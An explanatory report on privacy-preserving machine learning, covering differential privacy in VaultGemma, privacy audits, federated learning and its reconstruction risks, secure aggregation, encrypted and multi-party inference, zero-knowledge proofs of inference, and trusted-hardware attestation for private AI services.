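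### How private training works

In the survey, people randomise their own answers and nobody has to trust the researcher. That method needs a lot of noise, and developers seldom use it for anything as complex as machine learning. They usually collect the raw data and add noise during training instead. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples, giving each example the same small chance of being in it.
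2. Calculate each example's gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters so that it predicts that example better. Then clip the gradient by shrinking it if its length is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size to get a noisy average, and use it to update the model.
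5. Add the privacy loss from this step to the running total.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, so the developer knows how much noise is needed to hide that change. Without clipping, a single unusual email could shift the total by more than the noise could hide. Choosing examples at random for each step also helps, because an attacker can't know which steps used a given example.

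Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), training ran for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 examples per batch and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. The noise depends on the clipping limit, not the number of examples, so its effect on the average shrinks as the batch grows, which is why the batches are so large. With 518 examples per batch, the noise in the average would be a thousand times larger. Private training therefore takes a lot of computing power, and Google used 2,048 chips for a model that is small by current standards.

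Simply adding up the privacy losses would limit each of the 100,000 steps to an ε of only 0.00002 to keep the total at 2. More precise accounting methods allow a much larger ε per step because they take into account that the losses partly cancel out and that most batches don't include any given example.

A program can also depart from the theory used to calculate its privacy guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that common programs give weaker protection than their developers report because of how the programs average over a batch. One likely reason is that when a program divides by the batch's actual size, adding one person's example slightly changes the weight of everyone else's.

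Developers can also leave model tuning out of the total privacy loss they report. They often train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the best one, and that choice can reveal something about the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, therefore recommends that stated privacy guarantees account for this tuning.

### What one unit of data means

Differential privacy is defined as protecting one person's data, but developers often protect a smaller unit. Near and Darais consider the choice of this unit of privacy more important in many ways than ε.

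In one example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit of privacy is a single purchase and ε is 1, the stand can publish its total after adding noise of about one latte. Anyone who knows about the other 22 purchases can then work out that customer's total to within a few lattes. If the unit is a customer, the stand can also truthfully claim ε = 1, but it has to add noise of several hundred lattes or count only the first few purchases by each person.

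The same problem affects more sensitive data. Protecting each taxi trip separately hides any one journey, but it may not hide where a regular passenger lives.

It is hard to say whose data a piece of text is. An email by one person may describe another, and a person's name may appear in thousands of documents. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long document fills several sequences, several short ones can share a sequence, and each repeat of a sequence counts as a separate unit. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. For a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the ε values add up to 14, and the likelihood ratio could in theory reach 1.2 million.

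A developer can also report the same guarantee with different values of ε. Near and Darais describe one that could be reported either as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first version's much lower ε makes the protection look stronger, although it is the same. Two values of ε are comparable only if the unit and δ are the same.

### VaultGemma and the price of privacy

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The 13 trillion tokens in Google's dataset would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, which is larger than Near and Darais would want. This is probably a minor weakness in practice, because no step in this kind of training publishes a record outright.

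Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain what the guarantee means for a user. VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can learn one that appears in many.

Google tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about three in a million for this test. The same kind of test detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model, which makes the null result much more convincing.

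VaultGemma did far worse than the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size on most ability tests. Google compares it with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

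General knowledge suffered most, as expected from a method that stops a model from learning anything it sees only once. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference.

A model that hasn't learned a fact may also make one up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. They asked it to write articles on those subjects and had software check each claim. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With ε = 16 the figure was 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning.

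These differences are small, and the one for ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. The software also disagreed fairly often with human readers, who found a larger gap. In the better articles, the original Wikipedia text supported 54% of the claims by the non-private model and 32% of those by the private model with ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to recur several times in the data before a privately trained model learns it. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records should worry about this loss of accuracy as much as about leaks.

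Many developers avoid some of the drawbacks of differential privacy by using it only for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. The VaultGemma Team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorised before fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left the model's earlier knowledge largely intact. This helps accuracy, but it also suggests that private fine-tuning won't remove an email the model has already memorised.

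### Turning epsilon into an attacker's odds

The definition also limits how well anyone can do at membership inference. An attacker's detection rate is the share of training records they correctly identify, and their false alarm rate is the share of other records they wrongly flag. For any attack:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ

If δ is close to zero and the attacker accepts 1% false alarms, the limits are:

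| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 2, an attacker can detect at most about 7.4% of the training records. Suppose they test 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the data. They will wrongly flag about 99 people and correctly flag seven at most, so someone they flag has only about a 7% chance of being in the data. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. (The definition also applies with the two datasets swapped, and that version caps the detection rate at 99.97%.)

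A model trained with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack, because the limit ε sets has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers usually know far less. Even models that Hayes and colleagues trained without differential privacy resisted a strong attack fairly well. Near and Darais write that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, that many real systems have used values up to 20, and that the higher values don't always protect people. When a developer reports ε = 8, most of the evidence that its model is private has to come from attempts to attack it.

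### What an audit can refute

An auditor can use the same formula in reverse. They attack the model, measure the two rates and calculate the smallest ε that is compatible with them:

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false alarm rate)

If an attack detects 20% of the training records with a 1% false alarm rate, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer that claimed ε = 2 for those records has made a mistake in the code, the accounting or the description of the unit, but we can't tell which from the audit alone.

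To measure the rates, auditors need to know exactly which records the model was trained on. They usually plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and hold out a second set of the same kind. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used 3,000 canaries in each set while fine-tuning a Google model on emails from the company Enron. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning raised the probability the model assigned to it. If the planted canaries mostly score higher than the held-out ones, the model reveals which canaries it was trained on.

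The number of canaries matters because both rates are estimates. *SnapAudit* (2025) cautiously uses the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false alarm rate. Suppose the auditor finds the 20% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate above with 3,000 canaries in each set. With a 95% confidence limit on each rate, the smallest compatible ε falls from 3.0 to about 2.6, which still refutes a claim of 2. With only 100 canaries in each set, it falls to about 1.1, so the audit can't refute the claim.

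Auditors can get a higher estimate of ε from the same results if they assume that the privacy loss follows the pattern of bell-curve noise. Mitchell and colleagues and *SnapAudit* both measure leakage this way. Under that assumption, a 20% detection rate with a 1% false alarm rate implies an ε of about 7 when δ is 10⁻⁵. The assumption is reasonable for DP-SGD, but before comparing two audits, a reader needs to know whether each auditor made it.

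A low audit result can't confirm a privacy claim, because the attack may have been weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes better canaries for auditing image classifiers. In some settings, they raised the lower bound on ε to several times what earlier methods had found. The models were no less private than before, so anyone who had taken the earlier bounds as estimates of ε would have badly underestimated it.

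Audits can also test whether it is safe to publish synthetic data generated by a model trained on private records. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on such data and attacked that model. They could often tell which canaries were in the first model's training data, even though the second model was not trained on the original emails. Synthetic data has a privacy guarantee only if the model that generated it was trained with differential privacy.

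Few outsiders can run a strong audit. Planting canaries requires the developer's cooperation before training starts. The attack that Hayes and colleagues used needs no canaries, but the attacker has to train many similar models for comparison, 128 in most of their experiments. Training that many frontier models would be far too expensive, and an outsider seldom knows enough about the developer's training methods to make similar models.

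Outsiders can check the privacy arithmetic more easily than they can check how Google trained the model. Google published VaultGemma's batch size, noise level and number of steps, so an expert who also knew the number of sequences could recalculate ε. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open library of tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. Google used parts of this library for VaultGemma. Anyone can look for errors in the code, but confirming that Google ran it with the published settings would take other evidence, such as a signed statement from trusted hardware.

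### How to judge a stated guarantee

Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. At the top are ε and the unit of privacy, in the middle is the software, and lower down are security, the people who have to be trusted and the collection of the data. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε means little if the software is faulty or if thieves can copy the raw data. VaultGemma's published documents answer most of the questions that the pyramid raises:

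| Question | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | At most 2.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What is the unit? | One sequence of 1,024 tokens, with repeats counted separately |
| Which stages of training does the guarantee cover? | All of the initial training, but not the tool that splits text into tokens |
| Is the software open to inspection? | Google's privacy libraries are |
| Who sees the raw data? | Google |
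| Has the developer released anything else based on the same data? | Yes, the non-private Gemma 2 models |

Near and Darais warn that differential privacy does not reduce the risks from other releases based on the same data. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of text as Gemma 2, and found that Gemma 2 had memorised some of that text. Someone whose email is in the mixture gains little from VaultGemma's guarantee, because an attacker can download Gemma 2 instead. VaultGemma is good evidence that Google can train a model with differential privacy, but much weaker evidence that the people in this dataset are safe.

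A complete set of answers doesn't settle whether a guarantee is good enough. NIST scientist Gary Howarth, who worked on the guidelines, said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". NIST meant the draft as a first step towards standards and certification, which would let people who don't know the mathematics rely on someone else's check.

### What the guarantee leaves open

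A differential privacy guarantee doesn't show that a company was entitled to the data. A company could steal a million medical records and train on them with ε = 0.1, and its guarantee would be as valid as that of a hospital that had asked every patient for consent. Near and Darais write that the strongest protection is not to collect the data, and that differential privacy shouldn't be an excuse to collect more than necessary.

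Differential privacy also permits conclusions about groups, as in the earlier example of smokers and lung cancer. An insurer could use a differentially private model to learn that people in a certain neighbourhood get ill more often, and then raise premiums for residents who never gave it any data.

A model can also learn information about one person if enough documents repeat it. A guarantee like VaultGemma's protects each sequence separately, so the model may still learn a false rumour that hundreds of websites have copied. A best-selling author has the same problem if text from the book appears in many sequences.

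People in small groups stand out more in the data, so protecting them may take more noise, which makes the results about them less accurate. A private medical model could therefore work worst for patients with rare diseases.

In the usual form of private training, the developer also holds all the raw data, which the guarantee doesn't protect from employees or thieves.

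## Training and computing without pooling the data

A developer that never collects people's raw data can't lose it to thieves or let employees read it. In federated learning, the developer trains a shared model while the data stays on the phones or in the hospitals that recorded it. Cryptography also lets a company add up model updates or answer prompts that it can't read. These methods reduce how much people have to trust the company, but some trust is still needed. For example, people may have to trust that two companies won't secretly combine what they know.

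### A round of federated learning

Federated learning proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participating devices or sites.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the average to the model.

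Suppose one hospital has 300 scans and its training raises a parameter by 0.2, while another has 100 scans and raises the same parameter by 0.6. The server raises the parameter by the weighted average, (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3. It then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

The method works for large models. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories have used it to train language models on proprietary data they could not share. In a separate project, four government supercomputers that held different kinds of chemistry problems jointly trained a model with seven billion parameters. The shared model consistently did better than the models each site trained alone.

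Federated learning has no central store of raw data, so a thief would have to break into each site separately. But Kotevska and colleagues warn that it reduces data movement without reducing risk, because the model updates can reveal the data used to compute them.

### What an update reveals

A very simple model might multiply each input by a parameter, add up the results and add a constant. Suppose it trains on one example with the inputs 3, 0 and 5, and its prediction is off by 2. The standard training method changes each parameter in proportion to the error times the input, which gives 6, 0 and 10, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone, which gives 2. Anyone who sees the update can divide 6, 0 and 10 by 2 and recover the inputs exactly. If the inputs count how often each word appears in a text message, whoever runs the server can tell which words the person typed.

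Reconstruction is harder for language models, because they have many layers and an update usually mixes several texts, but it is still possible. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt text from updates to a Google model with four billion parameters. When they added random noise to the updates as a defence, the best earlier attack recovered almost nothing, while theirs still scored above 70% on a measure of how many words match the original. Anyone who had tested this defence with the earlier attack would have concluded that it worked. The result is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, because noise gives a strong guarantee only if there is enough of it.

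Two other common measures are also unreliable. Participants can train on many texts at once in the hope that no single text can be recovered, but *SOMP* (2026) presents a way to separate them. They can also send updates only for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a large model, but *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on those updates.

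Kalikman and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but studies everything it receives. A malicious server could alter the model it sends out so that participants' updates leak more of their data. Participants might notice the change if they can inspect the model, but few phone owners are likely to try.

### Adding up updates that the server can't read

The server needs only the average of the updates, so it doesn't have to see any individual one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way for phones to hide their updates and still let the server add them up.

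Suppose devices A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one device adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The mask is 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 8 for B and C.

| Device | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 8 | 10 |
| C | 9 | − 2 − 8 | −1 |

The server adds 11, 10 and −1 and gets 20, which is also the sum of 4, 7 and 9, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real updates contain millions of numbers, and the masks come from such a large range that the server can learn nothing about an original number from its masked version.

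Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has 11 + 10 = 21 instead of 11, the correct total for A and B, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. So at the start, each device splits the key to its masks into pieces and gives the pieces to the other devices. A large enough group of devices can put C's key back together, and the server uses the key to work out C's masks, 2 and 8, and subtracts them from 21.

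This creates a new danger if C was only slow. When C's −1 arrives, the server can add back 2 and 8 and learn that C's value is 9. Each device therefore also adds a personal mask. If C's is 6, C sends 5 instead of −1, and adding back 2 and 8 gives the server only 15. The other devices help the server remove the personal mask of a device that finished or the paired masks of a device that dropped out, but never both for the same device.

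A cheating server might tell A that C finished and tell B that C dropped out, to collect both kinds of mask. In the stricter version of the protocol, the devices sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures before they release anything. A server could also invent devices. If A and B are fake, it can subtract their known values, 4 and 7, from the total of 20. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a registry of device identities, which a trusted party has to run. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a server that falsely lists live participants as dropouts in a later variant of the protocol. The participants refuse to cooperate if the list of dropouts is too long.

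Secure aggregation has low overhead by the standards of cryptography. With 1,024 users who each send about a million numbers, traffic is 1.73 times what it would be without protection. With 16,384 users who each send about 17 million numbers, it is 1.98 times.

Masking contributions gives little protection in small groups. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes how hospitals in Heidelberg and Utrecht trained a model to outline organs on children's scans. With only two participants, either could use the average and its own contribution to work out the other's, even if both were masked. The hospitals' firewalls also blocked a direct connection, so they exchanged the model's weights through a cloud storage service, which gave attackers another place to look for them.

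Even in a large group, the total can reveal that someone typed a rare word, though not who. Hiding the word's presence requires differential privacy.

### Computing on encrypted data

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model usually has to let the provider read it. With homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts the prompt, the provider runs the model on it in encrypted form, and only the customer can decrypt the answer.

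A toy version of homomorphic encryption needs only division with remainders. The customer picks a secret number, 1,001, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it. The value 4 becomes 4 + 3 × 1,001 = 3,007, and 7 becomes 7 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,012. The server, which doesn't have the secret number, adds the two and returns 8,019. The customer divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 11, which is 4 + 7. If the server multiplies instead, it returns 15,071,084, and the remainder is 28, or 4 × 7.

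This toy scheme is easy to break, so real schemes also add small random errors. In the scheme most of these language model systems use, an encrypted number can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the server has to refresh it. Refreshing is slow, and generating one token with the smallest version of GPT-2 took 1,072 refreshes in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026).

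Processing an encrypted prompt has become much faster. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that Llama-3-8B took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, a chip made for AI data centres. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that a model of the same size took 94.5 seconds to process a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

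Writing the answer takes far longer because the model has to run again for every token. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a graphics chip for models up to Llama-3-8B, so a 200-token answer would take about 4 to 23 hours. Kanpak and Unat's system takes about 9 minutes per token even for the smallest GPT-2, but it also chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready instead of decrypting a result and sending back a token at every step.

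The customer keeps the key, so the provider's employees can't read the prompt even if they copy everything on the server, though the provider still learns how long the prompt is. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. If the provider secretly ran a cheaper model, the answer would be worse and the encryption wouldn't reveal the swap.

### Splitting data among several parties

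In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Secure aggregation is a special case that only computes sums, while the general method can run a whole language model.

Suppose a customer wants to multiply a private value, 7, by a model weight of 3. The customer splits 7 into two random-looking shares, 20 and −13, and sends each to a server run by a different company. One server computes 3 × 20 = 60 and the other computes 3 × −13 = −39. The customer adds the results and gets 21. Neither server learns the 7, as long as the shares come from a large enough range.

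The servers could do this without communicating. They have to exchange messages to multiply or compare two hidden numbers, and a language model does both constantly, so network communication takes up a large part of the running time.

*FuseFSS* (2026) reduces the waiting time by preparing secret keys in advance. Two servers then process 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds, but that run uses up 160 GB of key material, which would take about two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

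Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and projected their costs to larger models. These are the costs of generating one token:

| Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, with keys prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds, 12–19 GB of traffic | 2 minutes, 58 GB | 6 minutes, 188 GB |
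| Three servers | 3 minutes, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| Customer and server, mixing both techniques | 14 minutes, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

The top row leaves out the keys, which would total about 1.4 TB per request for a model with 70 billion parameters. Without protection, such a model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues estimate that the private versions need a thousand to a hundred thousand times the normal computing resources. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion.

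The projections are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The row for homomorphic encryption looks pessimistic next to *ROSETTA*'s 1.3 to 6.8 minutes, although the two systems ran under different conditions. Such differences are the norm in this field. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one whose published results were directly comparable. A company that advertises "private inference in ten seconds" should therefore state how large the model was, whether the time includes preparation and what the customer had to assume about the servers.

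The two-server design protects the customer's data only if the servers don't collude. If they add 20 and −13, they get the customer's 7, and the customer wouldn't be able to tell, because the answer would be the same. Whoever prepares the keys in advance must also stay independent, because with one server's help they could remove the masks. A regulator can check who owns the companies and what their contracts forbid, but can't rule out a secret agreement.

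### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer can use one to show which model produced an answer while keeping its weights secret.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. It then sends an answer with a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced it. In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer proves each layer of the model separately, and the person checking compares the fingerprint with that of the announced model. If a red team's report included the fingerprint of the version it attacked, a regulator could check that customers were getting the same weights. The proof wouldn't cover filters or other safeguards outside the model unless the developer included them.

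A cryptographic proof of inference takes much longer to produce than to check. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds per run for the 13-billion-parameter version. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

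A regulator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the regulator had picked. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of its answers and could not produce a valid proof for any of those, asking for 300 random proofs would expose it about 95% of the time. The real detection rate would be lower, because two models often choose the same next word. At 388 seconds each, for one token per answer, the 300 proofs would take about 32 hours of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI* offers a check that needs much less computing and takes 12 milliseconds to verify, but it discloses the values and weights along a path through the network, which is more than a zero-knowledge proof would reveal.

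Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for a 512-token challenge that range from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. By comparison, one training step for VaultGemma, Google's differentially private model, used more than 500 million tokens.

### Who has to be trusted

| Technique | Whom people still have to trust | What an outsider can check | What stays unproved |
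|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The server, which could reconstruct data, and every site that holds data | The training software and what it sends out | That the updates and the finished model don't reveal the data |
| Secure aggregation | Enough real, honest participants, and whoever registers them | The protocol, the device software and the registry | That the total reveals nothing about anyone |
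| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever wrote the encryption software | That only encrypted data leaves the customer's device | That the provider ran the promised model |
| Multi-party computation | The servers not to collude, and whoever prepares the keys | Who owns and runs the servers | That nobody combined the shares |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever wrote and reviewed the proof system | The proof itself | That the inputs were accurate and lawful |

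All of these techniques can work as intended on bad data. In federated learning the developer can't look at the records, so it may not notice that one hospital labels its scans differently or had no right to use them. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the hospitals may have different security policies, data formats and approval procedures. An auditor checking whether the data was sound and lawfully used would probably have to visit each hospital.

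Cryptography doesn't make a model behave better. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will still give it under encryption, and the provider will find it harder to notice.

A company may also use a protected system for only some of the data it handles. A keyboard app could train its model by federated learning and still upload what people type for advertising. A provider could offer encrypted processing but send requests to an ordinary server at busy times. Homomorphic encryption protects customers best, because they can encrypt the prompt themselves with software that they or someone they trust has inspected, so the provider never receives a readable copy.

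In federated learning, each site has to decide whether to run someone else's code on its private data. Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which developers and independent reviewers sign the code and each site chooses which reviewers to trust. There are no shared standards for this yet, and nobody has validated a way to measure how much information shared weights leak in a large federation. Signatures also show only which program the reviewers approved, not whether the company's own server is running it.

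## Trusted hardware and private AI services

A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives people a way to check which program a company's server is running. It is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner can't read what happens inside. A TEE encrypts data in memory while the server is using it. Companies have long encrypted data stored on disks and sent over networks, but Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt normally sits in the server's memory in readable form while a model processes it.

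The processor decrypts the data and runs the model as usual inside the sealed part, so it doesn't need the minutes per token that homomorphic encryption takes. But people have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever wrote the program.

### How attestation works

A customer can't see from a distance whether a server's protection is switched on or which program it protects. Attestation provides this information in a certificate that the hardware signs. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the process for AI services, some of which he has reviewed as a volunteer. It works roughly like this:

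1. The provider publishes its source code and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The provider starts the program on a protected server. The hardware computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs a certificate containing it, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's software, called the client, checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
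4. If they match, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the program on the protected server can decrypt it. If they don't match, the client sends nothing.
5. The program runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. Public logs keep the certificates and the changes to the code, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

Suppose an employee secretly adds a line of code that saves every prompt. The altered program has a new fingerprint, so clients refuse to use it. The employee could publish the new version to make the fingerprints match, but then anyone could find the extra line. If nobody reads the published code, though, clients will accept the certificate and send their prompts.

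### Google's verifiable federated learning

Outsiders couldn't see what Google's servers did with the updates from people's phones, which was a problem for its earlier privacy claims. Google has used this hardware to solve that problem. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a new system on 2 October 2026, and a paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describes it in detail. Google uses the system to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

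In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers train the model inside TEEs. This no longer fits the usual definition of federated learning, in which raw data stays on the device. Google redefined the term in 2024 to depend on who controls the data and which programs may use it.

Before uploading anything, the phone looks up two entries in a public log. One identifies the encryption key-management software, which itself runs in TEEs. The other is an access policy, which contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it. The phone ties its data to that policy, and the key manager gives the decryption key only to programs the policy allows. The keys expire after a set time, though Google enforces this only on a "best-effort basis".

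The training program adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and Google's staff see only the noisy results. Anyone can read the program to check that it adds enough noise. In an example policy from the paper, the program also contains a cap on the total privacy loss. Google can keep secret some of the code that processes each user's data, but auditors can see how the published program uses that code's output.

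A crash could undermine these protections if restarting let Google repeat a round of training that had already produced a result. Google would then have two results with different noise, and their average would reveal more about the data than either alone. The key manager therefore records the latest released result, and a restarted program can't resume from an earlier point.

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one on Japanese and English models. They measured privacy loss in zCDP, a measure related to epsilon that suits noise that follows a bell curve. As with epsilon, smaller values mean stronger privacy.

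| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that contributed to the Japanese model | 8.5 million, over 38 days of training | 17.8 million, from about 6 days of uploads |
| Noise needed for an English model with a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| zCDP of the English model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Under the old system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point to train the Japanese model, but 20.5 million of them never received any work, and another 6.5 million started but never finished. Under the new system, phones upload some data, which takes much less effort than training a model, so few fail to finish. The new system also needs less noise because all the data is there before training starts, and the program can use each device's data equally often. In one comparison, the most times any device took part fell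 from eight to three, which reduced the noise needed to hide a device.

Google describes the change in the English model as a privacy budget three times smaller. That is true of zCDP, but a standard formula converts a zCDP of ρ to epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, epsilon falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, a factor of about 1.8 rather than three. With Gaussian noise and a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker trying to identify the contributing devices could detect at most about 12% of them under the old guarantee and 5% under the new one. The unit of privacy is a whole device, which protects people much better than VaultGemma's unit, a single sequence of text.

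In the live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one, and changed its suggestions about as often. This test showed equal quality with more privacy, though Google says the system can improve accuracy. Outsiders can't check the typing results the way they can check the training program.

The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need protected graphics chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that only the newest hardware, such as Nvidia's B200, fully protects both the main processor and the graphics chip, and proposes a way to verify private training on older graphics chips. Either approach could eventually supply the signed record that VaultGemma lacks, showing that the developer trained the model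 with the published settings.

### What the private AI services let outsiders inspect

Several companies now offer or plan to offer private inference, which means running a trained model on protected hardware so that the provider can't read the prompts or answers.

| Service | Status | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Software images of each release, a public log and some source code |
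| NEAR AI Cloud | On sale | Attestation, code and configuration |
| Cohere Model Vault (encrypted tier) | On sale since 16 September 2026 | Attestation reports, with the code to follow |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Early test since November 2026 | A white paper, with verifiable hardware promised |
| Anthropic | White paper | The design of a possible service |

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log, and Apple gives researchers tools to run that software on a Mac. This is unusually open for Apple, but the company makes the phone, the server's chip and the software, so a customer who distrusts Apple has no independent manufacturer to rely on. Google and Meta have similar services for phones, and Daly and colleagues note that these systems vary in their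 guarantees and in how much outsiders can inspect.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, charges businesses no more for its private AI service than for its ordinary dedicated servers. The service uses protected processors from Intel or AMD together with Nvidia graphics chips. Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, and that it plans to publish the code that runs its models so auditors can check that it doesn't log prompts. Kerner couldn't establish whether the hardware is verified for each request or only when the server starts. A report that arrives with the answer is too late to protect the prompt, so the client has to check the server before sending anything.

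OpenAI's service is at a much earlier stage. OpenAI first presented it on 29 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The company promises that others will be able to verify the hardware's security independently. It also plans to combine automated safety checks with zero data retention, so that it can review possible misuse without its staff reading what customers wrote.

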